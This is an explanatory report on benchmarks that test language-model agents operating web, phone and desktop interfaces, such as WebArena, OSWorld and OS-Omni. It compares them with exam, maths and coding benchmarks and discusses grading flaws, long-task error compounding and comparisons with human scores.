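# Benchmarks of language models operating user interfaces, compared with reasoning, coding and exam benchmarks

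## How interface benchmarks differ from exam, maths and coding tests

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text, and now usually images, to continue whatever input it receives. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most well-known benchmarks resemble a written exam. The model receives a question and returns an answer, which a program checks against a key.

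An interface benchmark requires a model to reach a goal, such as cancelling an order in a web shop or tidying up a spreadsheet, by taking many steps through a web, phone or desktop interface made for people. After each click or keystroke, the model receives the changed screen. The score depends on what the model has accomplished by the end. Two of the best-known interface benchmarks are WebArena, which uses working copies of websites, and OSWorld, which uses a full desktop computer.

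### Exams, maths and code

The classic exam benchmark is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. One question, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), lists four statements about bromine at standard temperature and pressure, and the model earns the point by answering "B". GPQA is harder. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got only 34% right after spending more than half an hour on each question with web access, while experts got 65%. The "Diamond" subset keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most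 non-experts did not. It is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists the top model at 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. MMLU had the same problem, so Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, throwing out any that the models of the day could answer. Some of the questions are multiple-choice, and others need a short exact answer.

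Even exam marking can go wrong. A model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong format gets no credit, which can push its score below random guessing, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs many of these tests. The answer key can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Another question, on metal fatigue, depends on a number of load cycles for which engineers use both one million and ten million, but the key allows only ten million.

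Maths tests follow the exam pattern, but with longer reasoning before the answer. The AIME, a US school competition that model developers have adopted as a benchmark, has fifteen problems per paper, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. FrontierMath consists of original research-style problems, and a typical one would take a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. Our World in Data explains that a correct final answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. The model submits its answer as Python code, may run Python while it works, and gets no marks for its reasoning. Experts wrote the problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, leaving a set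 of 338.

Early coding tests also resembled exams. In HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, the model receives the first line and description of a short Python function and writes the rest, and a program runs the function on test inputs. There are 164 such problems, each answered in a single reply. In SWE-bench, the model receives the code of an existing project and has to change it to resolve a bug report or feature request. The reports and requests come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose developers have already resolved them. According to OpenAI, which helped produce a cleaned-up 500-task version called SWE-bench Verified, the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded) runs tests that fail on the old code and pass on the developers' own fix. Terminal-Bench is even less like an exam. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal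 Capabilities* (2026), each of its 89 tasks contains an instruction, an isolated computer environment, a test suite and a worked solution. The tasks include compiling software, training models and configuring systems.

Tests of code catch only what their writers thought to check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review changes that passed the SWE-bench tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Tests seem to reject valid changes less often, as METR found only one issue where this had happened in a small check of 27. Epoch AI estimates on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page in September 2026 was 97%, so the remaining failures may be due as much to faulty tasks as to the models' limitations.

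### Interaction and interface

This report uses "interaction benchmark" to mean any test in which each action changes what the model sees next. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are examples, as are games and tests in which the model calls software tools and reads what they return. A model usually works through a SWE-bench task in several steps. In Epoch AI's set-up, it takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the output before choosing the next. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the standard Terminal-Bench agent, in which the model sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open between turns.

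Interface benchmarks are the part of that class in which the model must act through a web, phone or desktop interface made for people. Terminals fall outside this narrower class because they take and return only text. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject by a main loop in which the agent sends commands and receives text, and the state of the machine carries over from one command to the next. Most of this definition also applies to agents that use a browser. Planning, memory and recovery from errors matter in both settings, but the browser agent must also read a crowded screen.

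There can be few interface benchmarks even when there are many interaction benchmarks, and evidence about one class doesn't necessarily apply to the other. The boundary between them is also sometimes unclear. For example, an agent with access to a desktop computer's terminal may complete an office task without opening the office program.

### The parts of an interface task

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, give a compact formal definition. A task is

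x = (E, s₀, p, V)

where E is an interactive environment, s₀ its initial state, p an instruction in ordinary language and V a verification function. An agent, meaning a model together with the software that lets it observe and act repeatedly, works on the task until it stops or reaches a limit. It leaves behind a trajectory τ, the record of its observations and actions, and a final state s_T. The score is

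r = V(τ, s_T)

and a benchmark is a collection of such tasks. V is the grader written as a function. It is usually a program, though some benchmarks use another language model.

Exam questions are a limiting case of the same scheme. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about question answering in general, where the environment consists only of the supplied material, which the system reads but does not change. V can therefore inspect only the answer.

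Graders for interface tasks mostly inspect the state of the environment, because there are usually many ways to reach the same result. For example, an agent can find an order through the search box or the account menu. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier tests that compared the agent's actions with a recorded sequence, since this penalises agents that take another valid route. Its graders look at the website's database or the resulting page to check, for instance, whether the shop now has the order. If the task is a question, such as "When did I last buy shampoo?", they also check the text of the answer.

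Each attempt at a task is a loop. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models it as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions change the state of the environment and the agent has only an incomplete view of each state. The harness, which is the software around the model with its prompts, tools, memory and limits, passes the instruction and the current observation to the model. The model returns an action, and the harness carries it out, collects a new observation and repeats the process. In OSWorld the loop ends when the model declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of turns. The model earns credit for declaring a task impossible if it is.

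Observations come in several forms. A screenshot is an image of the whole screen, 1920 by 1080 pixels in Aggarwal and colleagues' set-up. On the web, the harness can instead supply the HTML from which the browser builds the page. This source is complete but long. An accessibility tree is a structured text description of what is on the screen, originally made for screen readers. It lists each element's role (such as link or button), text and properties, and is much more compact than the HTML. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) presents a common software layer for web benchmarks, which adds an error message to the observation if the last action failed.

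The form of the observation partly determines the form of the action. An agent that works from a screenshot clicks on pixel coordinates, so it needs grounding, the ability to find the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. An agent that works from an accessibility tree can name the element. WebArena might show a line reading "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent replies with a click on 1582, so it only has to choose from a list instead of working out where to click. *WorkArena* (2024) also allows arbitrary Python code that drives the browser directly. In OSWorld, mouse and keyboard actions are themselves lines of Python, so an agent can put them inside a loop.

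Two agents on the same task can therefore face different problems, and more information isn't always better. Xie and colleagues found that the accessibility tree helped some models and misled others. The harness can also carry out a correct action incorrectly. Aggarwal and colleagues found one that scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down, and common input software that typed ">" instead of "<". The score alone doesn't distinguish such faults from the model's mistakes, just as an exam score doesn't show whether a correct answer was marked wrong because of its format.

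### A spreadsheet total, from start state to verdict

In an invented example, the environment is a virtual desktop with a spreadsheet program. In the start state, the file expenses.xlsx is open, cells B2 to B6 hold 120, 75.50, 310, 42 and 98.50, and B7, next to the word "Total", is empty. The instruction is to put the total of the column in B7 and save the file. Afterwards, the grader copies the file from the virtual computer's disk and checks that B7 holds 646 and that the five amounts are unchanged. OSWorld's checking scripts fetch the final file in the same way for spreadsheet tasks.

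1. The first screenshot shows the sheet. The model clicks at pixel (412, 286), where it has located B7.
2. The next one shows a frame around B7. The model types =SUM(B2:B6) and presses Enter.
3. B7 now shows 646. The model presses Ctrl+S.
4. A dialog box has appeared, with a choice between the Excel format and the program's own. The model clicks the button that keeps Excel.
5. The dialog has gone. The model declares the task done, the grader reads 646 from the file, and the attempt passes.

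As an exam question, this task would only require adding five numbers, which is the easy part here. If the model had stopped after pressing Ctrl+S, it would have scored zero because the cell in the file on disk was still empty, even though the screen showed 646 behind the dialog. The formula would have overwritten the 98.50 and produced an error if the first click had landed one row too high, though the model could have undone the mistake if it noticed.

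A model that types the number 646 without a formula passes this check but would fail a stricter one, and the instruction doesn't settle which check is right. An agent with a terminal could also pass without using the spreadsheet window, by writing the total into the file with a few lines of Python, because the final state would be the same.

### What many steps add

A five-step task is short. In longer tasks the incomplete view becomes a problem, because a screenshot shows only part of one window and the agent has to remember the rest. How much it can remember depends on the harness. The harness that Aggarwal and colleagues used for the model Kimi keeps the current screenshot and the two before it, and condenses older turns into text. If the agent needs an amount from a receipt it saw forty steps earlier, it can use it only if that text includes it.

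The environment can also change without any action by the agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks, describes emails and chat messages that arrive partway through a task and change what the agent has to do. Timing matters even when no new messages arrive. After Aggarwal and colleagues sped up their infrastructure, an agent opened a "Save As" dialog but received a screenshot that didn't show it. The dialog appeared in the next screenshot, although the agent had taken no action in between. An agent that relies on the first screenshot may open the dialog again.

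Some actions in a user interface can't be undone. A student can change an exam answer until the paper is handed in, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Benchmark operators can reset the virtual machine so that one attempt doesn't affect the next, but this doesn't help the agent during an attempt. Even reversible mistakes carry over into later steps if the agent doesn't correct them. If it reads the wrong amount off a receipt, it may fill in the form, write the covering note and submit the claim without making another mistake, but the claim will still be wrong.

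There is a standard calculation for this, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any single error sinks the task, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. Put p at 99%. OSWorld tasks take about 30 steps, and

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so roughly three attempts in four succeed. On OSWorld 2.0 the model Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average, and

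0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04

The same agent, with the same accuracy at each step, now fails 24 times out of 25. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its chance of completing each step correctly. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps if p is 99%, and about 693 steps if p is 99.9%. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on an exam, but it makes the task the agent can complete half the time ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

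The formula is meant as an illustration, and its assumptions are too simple. It treats every step as independent and equally likely to succeed, and it allows no recovery from mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's odds of success stay constant from step to step. They gave each model a list pairing five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet when they answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowers accuracy.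 The more wrong answers they planted in the record, the further accuracy fell. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, so long tasks are harder than the constant-odds formula implies. Planted errors did not have this effect on newer models that reason before answering.

Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. If an agent never errs on half the tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half, its average step accuracy is still 99%. Over 30 steps it completes about 77% of tasks, close to the 74% above, but over 318 steps it completes 50%, compared with the 4% given by the formula. Agents with the same average step accuracy can therefore get very different results on long tasks, depending on whether their errors are spread evenly or concentrated in certain tasks.

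Recovering from errors has an equally large effect. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and completes 318 steps 73% of the time. People constantly correct their mistakes this way, such as by closing the wrong menu and opening the right one, but the agents tested on *OSWorld 2.0* spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

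A "step" is also not a fixed unit. On the same 50 OSWorld tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once with a new screenshot after every action and once with permission to send several actions together. It averaged 16.5 turns in the first run and 7.1 in the second, and its score was the same in both. The formula shows why length matters, but it can't be used to predict a particular agent's score.

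### The families side by side

| Family | What the model gets | What it produces | Who or what marks it | Steps | What can go wrong in marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam (MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam) | A question, often with options | A letter or short answer | A program with an answer key | One | Wrong key; right answer in the wrong format |
| Maths (AIME, FrontierMath) | A problem | A final number or expression | A program with an answer key | One answer, sometimes after running code | Faulty problem or key; no check of the reasoning |
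| Single-function coding (HumanEval) | A description of a function | The function's code | Tests that run the code | One | Tests that miss bugs |
| Repository and terminal work (SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench): interaction benchmarks | An instruction and a working environment | Changed code or a changed system | Tests that run on the result | Many | Tests that pass poor work or reject a valid alternative |
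| Web, phone and desktop work (WebArena, OSWorld): interface benchmarks | An instruction and a live screen or page | A changed state, sometimes with an answer | Scripts that inspect the state; sometimes a model | About 30 on OSWorld, 318 on OSWorld 2.0 | Checks that miss side effects or reject a valid result; harness faults that look like model errors |

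## The main benchmarks, from small web pages to whole desktops

An interface benchmark needs an environment and a way to recognise success in it, and both are much harder to provide with a real computer than with a toy web page. Since 2017 researchers have moved from toy pages to simulated shops, copies of working websites, phones and full desktops. Each move brought the tasks closer to ordinary computer use, but most also made the benchmark slower to run, harder to grade or more expensive to build.

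### Artificial pages and a simulated shop

World of Bits, published in 2017, treated web use as a sequence of mouse and keyboard actions that carry out an instruction in ordinary language. Its best-known part was MiniWoB, a collection of artificial pages only 160 pixels wide. A typical page holds a few buttons or a short form, and the task is to click the right button or pick a given date. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) describes the extended version, MiniWoB++, as a set of tasks that isolate common browser operations. Xie and colleagues count 125 of these tasks, each with its own checking function.

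Pages this small reset almost instantly, and the script that generates a page also holds the correct answer, so researchers could train agents by trial and error over a very large number of attempts. But the pages have none of the clutter of a real site, and an agent can learn them without learning to navigate anything larger. In 2022 DeepMind's CC-Net agent matched the average human score across MiniWoB++, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models.

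WebShop (2022) has longer tasks. Its developers filled a simulated shop with more than a million real product listings and collected about 12,000 shopping requests, each specifying details such as product type, colour, size and maximum price. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options and buys one item. A grading function compares the purchase with the request and gives partial credit for a near match. The same function can grade all 12,000 tasks, which made it easier to build a benchmark of that size. But every task is a purchase, so the benchmark tests only whether an agent can search, compare and buy. The best model in the original study fully met the request 29% of the time, compared with 59% for human experts.

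### Recordings of real websites

Mind2Web (2023) is more varied than WebShop. It contains recordings of people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with the page and the person's action saved at every step. A model receives one saved page at a time and has to choose the same element and action as the person did. Saved pages never change, and using them avoided the need to rebuild 137 websites, which would have been impractical.

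The drawback is that the model's actions have no effect. After a wrong choice, it still receives the next recorded page, as though it had chosen correctly. The original Mind2Web is therefore not strictly an interaction benchmark. Models cannot recover from mistakes, and, as in other tests based on recordings, they are penalised for taking valid alternative routes. Scoring each step separately also overstates how well models complete whole tasks. The best model in the original study got about half the steps right on familiar sites, but completed only about 5% of tasks without an error. A later version, Online-Mind2Web, tests agents on live sites, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8% on it in March 2026.

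Two other suites from 2023 mixed interaction with question answering. AgentBench combined eight environments, including a terminal, a database, a card game and versions of WebShop and Mind2Web, so its overall score depends only partly on interface skill. GAIA has 466 questions that usually require browsing, reading files or running calculations. Each has one short correct answer, which makes grading as simple as in an exam, but the grade doesn't show how the agent found the answer or whether it operated an interface at all. In the original study, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%.

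### Working websites that researchers can reset

WebArena (2023) combines realistic sites with the freedom to take any route. Zhou and colleagues set up their own copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and other sites, and filled them with data. An agent can post a message or cancel an order without affecting anyone, and the researchers can restore the original state afterwards. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are instructions with blanks, so one template can yield the same request for several products or customers.

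Running copies of a handful of sites is manageable, but it limits what the benchmark can cover, and the copies don't change as real websites do. In the original study, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. When Xie and colleagues gave 100 of the same tasks to their own participants, they completed 88%, and the median task took 35 seconds. The two human scores differ by almost ten points, which is a reason not to treat either as the human level.

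The newest WebArena results come from a corrected edition, WebArena-Verified. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on it, using both screenshots and the page's structure, and that the earlier GPT-5.2 scored 65.4%. The difference from the 14.41% scored on the original in 2023 is too large for the corrections alone to explain, but scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable.

Many WebArena tasks can be solved from text alone. VisualWebArena (2024) has 910 tasks that depend on images, such as finding a listing for an object that looks like the one in a photograph. It therefore tests vision better than WebArena does, but its graders have to judge pictures as well as database entries. The best model at release completed 16.4% of the tasks, while people completed 88.7%.

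WorkArena (2024) moved from consumer sites to ServiceNow, a commercial platform on which companies handle support requests, equipment orders and staff records. The agent filters long lists, fills in forms and orders items from a catalogue, on pages that are large and awkward, as they often are in business software. Xie and colleagues count about 23,000 task instances in the benchmark, but these come from only 29 templates. The number of instances makes it hard to memorise individual answers but adds little variety. The benchmark also depends on a product that the people running the tests don't control. In the original study, GPT-4 agents completed roughly half of the tasks, far more than on WebArena, although WebArena's websites look simpler to a person.

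### Phones and Windows

AndroidWorld (2024) runs on a simulated Android phone and has 116 tasks in 20 apps. Each run of a task uses new details, such as a different name or date, so an agent can't succeed by repeating memorised steps. The benchmark checks the results by reading the phone's files and app databases. Compared with web tasks, phone tasks add gestures, an on-screen keyboard and switching between apps. The benchmark only includes apps whose data the developers could set up and read, which excludes much of what people use on their phones. The best agent at release completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people.

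Windows Agent Arena (2024) tests agents on Windows, the operating system that most office workers use. It has 154 tasks, on which the best agent scored 19.5% and people 74.5%. Full desktops are slow to run, so the benchmark spreads its tasks over many cloud machines at once, which was its main technical contribution. This cut a full evaluation from more than ten hours to 20 minutes, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld. The lab adopted the same method. Windows also brings licensing problems, since anyone using OSWorld's own 43 Windows tasks must first activate a copy of the system.

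All of these benchmarks are now less prominent than OSWorld. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it reported results on three interface benchmarks: the repaired OSWorld, WebArena-Verified and Online-Mind2Web.

### OSWorld

In OSWorld (2024), the agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. It runs Ubuntu Linux and has a browser, an email program, office software, an image editor, a media player, a code editor and a terminal. Before each task, the benchmark restores the whole machine from a saved copy.

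The benchmark has 369 tasks. Eight of them need a Google Drive account and often fail to start properly, so Xie and colleagues allow a 361-task version. In the full set, 268 tasks involve a single program and 101 involve several. The developers took many of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and 84 from earlier benchmarks. Thirty tasks are impossible, often because a user on a forum had asked for a feature that doesn't exist.

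Most tasks are short. In one, a picture is already open in the image editor GIMP, and the agent has to fill the background layer with green without changing the object in front of it. This takes at least six actions, the median for the benchmark according to Epoch AI. A much longer task, which takes 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice papers against an answer key and enter the detailed results in a spreadsheet.

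Xie and colleagues chose to start with a file already open because people usually want help partway through their work. For the same reason, they prepared 302 different starting states. Each task also has its own combination of grading functions. One function collects evidence from the machine after the attempt, and another checks it. For example, to check whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, the first function copies the browser's cookie data and the second looks for entries from Amazon. If the correct answer changes over time, as a paper's citation count does, the grader looks up the current value when it marks the attempt.

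OSWorld has 134 of these judging functions, compared with five for WebArena. This let the developers add almost any program or task, but every new task needed its own setup and checks. Preparing a starting state took about an hour, and writing and testing the grader took another two. Nine computer science students spent a total of about 1,800 hours on the benchmark over three months.

In the first results, GPT-4 did best, completing 12.24% of tasks using the accessibility tree. No model that worked from screenshots alone exceeded 5.80%. The models were weakest on tasks that involved several programs, where the best result was 7.56%. People completed 72.36% of all tasks, and their scores varied little between types of software, from 70.51% for everyday programs such as the browser and email to 75% for tasks in the operating system.

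### OSWorld's scores since 2024

Progress on the original version was slow at first. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% from screenshots in October 2024. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic also reported a score of 22.0% with a better prompt and a limit of 50 steps instead of the usual 15. In July 2025, XLANG Lab released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, after working through more than 300 reported problems.

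The table shows results for selected single models. The figures for the repaired version come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results up to 7 August 2026.

| Date | Version | Model | Step budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | GPT-4, with accessibility tree | 15 | 12.24% |
| October 2024 | Original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 14.9% |
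| October 2024 | Original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 22.0% |
| July 2025 | Repaired | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Repaired | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Repaired | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| July 2026 | Repaired | Muse Spark 1.1 | 100 | 80.7% |
| August 2026 | Repaired | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Repaired | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

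Developers' own figures are similar. R&D World (2026) collected them in June and listed 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%.

The Intelligence-Indeed Agent had the highest official score in early August, at 90.2%. Unlike the single models in the table, it is an agentic framework, Xie and colleagues' term for one or more models organised into a fixed workflow, often with one model planning and another locating things on the screen. It can also act by running code, which the single models couldn't do in their official runs. Further gains may be small, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks.

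Scores rose from 12% to 86% because models improved, but also because the step budget increased from 15 to 100. In Yutori's copy of the results, the larger budget alone raises OpenAI's o3 from 9.1% to 23.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 42.9% to 62.9%. Image quality also affects scores. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, then 74.0% once the model could receive screenshots at their original resolution.

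Two of these conditions can be held fixed by comparing only general models that worked from screenshots alone and had 15 steps. The best score among them was 5.80% in the original study, 14.9% in October 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 31.9% in July 2025 (ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Thinking Vision Pro) and 42.9% in October 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The first two figures come from the original tasks and the last two from the repaired ones, so the repairs may explain some of the increase. Even so, most of this sevenfold improvement in about a year and a half is a real gain in ability. The remaining increase, to 86%, is harder to divide between better models and more generous conditions, because the official results include no 15-step run for the newest models.

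Small differences between the top scores mean little, because nearly all the official results come from a single run. With 361 tasks and a true success rate of 85%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the 2.6-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 is weak evidence that one is better at these tasks.

### What "above human" means

OpenAI said GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% surpassed human performance, which it gave as 72.4%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) makes the same comparison for the agents that had exceeded 85% by July. Both comparisons rely on the test of human performance that Xie and colleagues ran for the original paper.

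Their participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. The median task took them just under two minutes, though a significant number took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that they spent much of the extra time learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. The score of 72.36% therefore measures how accurate capable beginners are, and someone who edits images or builds spreadsheets every day would probably do better.

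It isn't clear why the students failed the other 28%. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, lack of motivation and broken tasks. XLANG Lab fixed many of the faults in 2025 but kept the old human score, so an agent's 86% and the students' 72% come from different versions of the test. The same students might score higher on the repaired version, because some answers that the original graders wrongly rejected would now pass.

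XLANG Lab itself wrote in 2025 that the best system, at 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. That figure is the system's score divided by the students' score, which assumes that people can do no better than the students did. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software, tested people who had never used programs such as Salesforce or SAP. They completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones, partly because they had to type data by hand in JSON, a strict format in which one missing comma is an error. The paper goes further than XLANG Lab and calls 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems, but agents have since passed the students' score on OSWorld, which shows that a beginner's score isn't a ceiling.

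The number of attempts can also make a comparison unfair. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that its agent scores 60.1% on OSWorld in one attempt. The score rises to 72.0% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, and to 77.0% with ten attempts, which the paper describes as surpassing human performance. The students' score does not allow for repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds only once in ten attempts, someone would also have to identify the successful one.

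Accuracy scores also don't measure speed. *OSExpert* (2026) compared agents with people who knew the software and found that the agents took about 5 to 50 times as long on its tasks. The agents were also less consistent, although most did well on OSWorld.

The best agents now score above 72.36% on OSWorld, which means they complete more of its tasks than computer-literate students did when using the software for the first time. In 2024, the best agents completed about a sixth as many tasks as the students. The newer scores don't show that agents are better than experienced users or can do an office worker's job, since most OSWorld tasks take a few minutes at most. XLANG Lab has responded with *OSWorld 2.0*, whose tasks take a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

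### One agent on six platforms

Most of these benchmarks test a single kind of device, so a high score may partly reflect practice on that device. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests the same agent on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The first release, from November 2026, has 48 tasks for each platform and 12 that involve both a desktop and an Android phone. The agent works from screenshots alone, and the harness blocks the Python modules that would let it edit files or run system commands directly.

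The researchers built 18 applications, including a bank, a shop and a travel-booking service, so that they could control the data. These appear in 180 of the 300 tasks. The graders can read every transfer and booking from the application's records, and no agent can spend real money. But much of the benchmark therefore uses software that nobody uses elsewhere. Running the full benchmark also requires Apple hardware. The developers plan to release harder sets of 300 tasks as agents improve, which should delay saturation, though scores from different sets won't be directly comparable.

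The human participants again had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks. Their success rates ranged only from 72.6% to 83.3% across the platforms and the desktop-and-phone tasks. The models' results were much less even:

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
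| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the seven rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

All three models beat the human score on Linux, the system that OSWorld uses, but fall far short of it on macOS and iOS. With 48 tasks per platform, each task is worth about two points, so gaps of 25 points or more are unlikely to be chance. The bottom rows need more caution because the 12 desktop-and-phone tasks count as much in the average as the 48 tasks on any one platform. This weighting puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, although GPT-6 Astra solved one more task, 201 to 200.

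Shen and colleagues attribute the unevenness to differences between platforms, such as the wheels for choosing dates on iPhones, but they don't test this. Developers may simply have trained their models more on Linux, which is free and easy to run in thousands of copies. Either way, a high OSWorld score is weak evidence of skill with computers in general.

The tasks' length also makes them difficult. People needed 67.5 steps on average, compared with the paper's figure of 15 for OSWorld. The paper also reports that the tasks took people 1.8 times as long as OSWorld's, but this compares an average with OSWorld's median. A few very slow tasks raise an average much more than a median, so the true ratio is probably lower. Some of the agents' failures would be costly in real life. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and a second made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated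 one and left out another.

### The benchmarks at release

| Benchmark | Environment | Tasks | What the grader checks | Best model at release | People at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ (2018) | Small artificial pages | 125 | State of the page | – | – |
| WebShop (2022) | Simulated shop | About 12,000 | Match between purchase and request | 29% | 59% |
| Mind2Web (2023) | Saved pages from 137 sites | 2,350 | Each step against a recording | About 5% of whole tasks | – |
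| WebArena (2023) | Self-hosted websites | 812 | Site data, pages and answers | 14.41% | 78.24% |
| VisualWebArena (2024) | Self-hosted websites with images | 910 | Site data, pages, answers and images | 16.4% | 88.7% |
| WorkArena (2024) | ServiceNow business software | About 23,000, from 29 templates | Platform data and answers | About half | – |
| OSWorld (2024) | Linux virtual machine | 369 | Files and system state | 12.24% | 72.36% |
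| AndroidWorld (2024) | Simulated Android phone | 116 | Phone files and app databases | 30.6% | 80% |
| Windows Agent Arena (2024) | Windows virtual machine | 154 | Files and system state | 19.5% | 74.5% |
| OS-Omni (2026) | Six platforms | 300 | Files and application records | 68.5% | 77.3% |

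## Three views of what interface benchmarks are worth

Researchers can draw different conclusions from a score of 86% on OSWorld. Some take the neglect view, that the score shows progress on something important that exams miss and too few benchmarks test. Others take the carry-over view, that the score is what they would expect from models that have improved at almost everything, and they doubt that interface tests add much. Still others take the validity view and doubt that the score measures interface skill. Validity here means whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The three views overlap, and one essay from 2025 contains arguments for two of them.

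### The neglect view

The argument runs as follows:

1. People do most of their computer work through web, phone and desktop interfaces.
2. This work requires them to look for missing information, keep track of what has changed and repair their mistakes.
3. Exam-style tests supply all the information at once and mark a single answer, so they reveal little about those abilities.
4. The tests that do require them are too few, or too unlike real use, to fill the gap.

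Better interface benchmarks would therefore reveal something important about models that current evaluation mostly misses.

The claim about exams is the easiest to support because it follows from their format. Multi-turn tests are only a partial remedy. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model in these tests still responds to prompts as they arrive and doesn't query a hidden environment for evidence. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Benchmarks* that many evaluations "under-measure" the ability to decide what information to acquire and how to use it.

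One of their tests uses situation puzzles, which are short, seemingly paradoxical stories with a hidden explanation. The model has 20 turns to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an answer. When six models had to answer from the story alone, they solved none of the 46 puzzles. The researchers deliberately chose stories that give too little information to solve the puzzle, so the result shows that a one-answer exam can't test how well a model fills such gaps. It doesn't prove that asking good questions is a separate ability.

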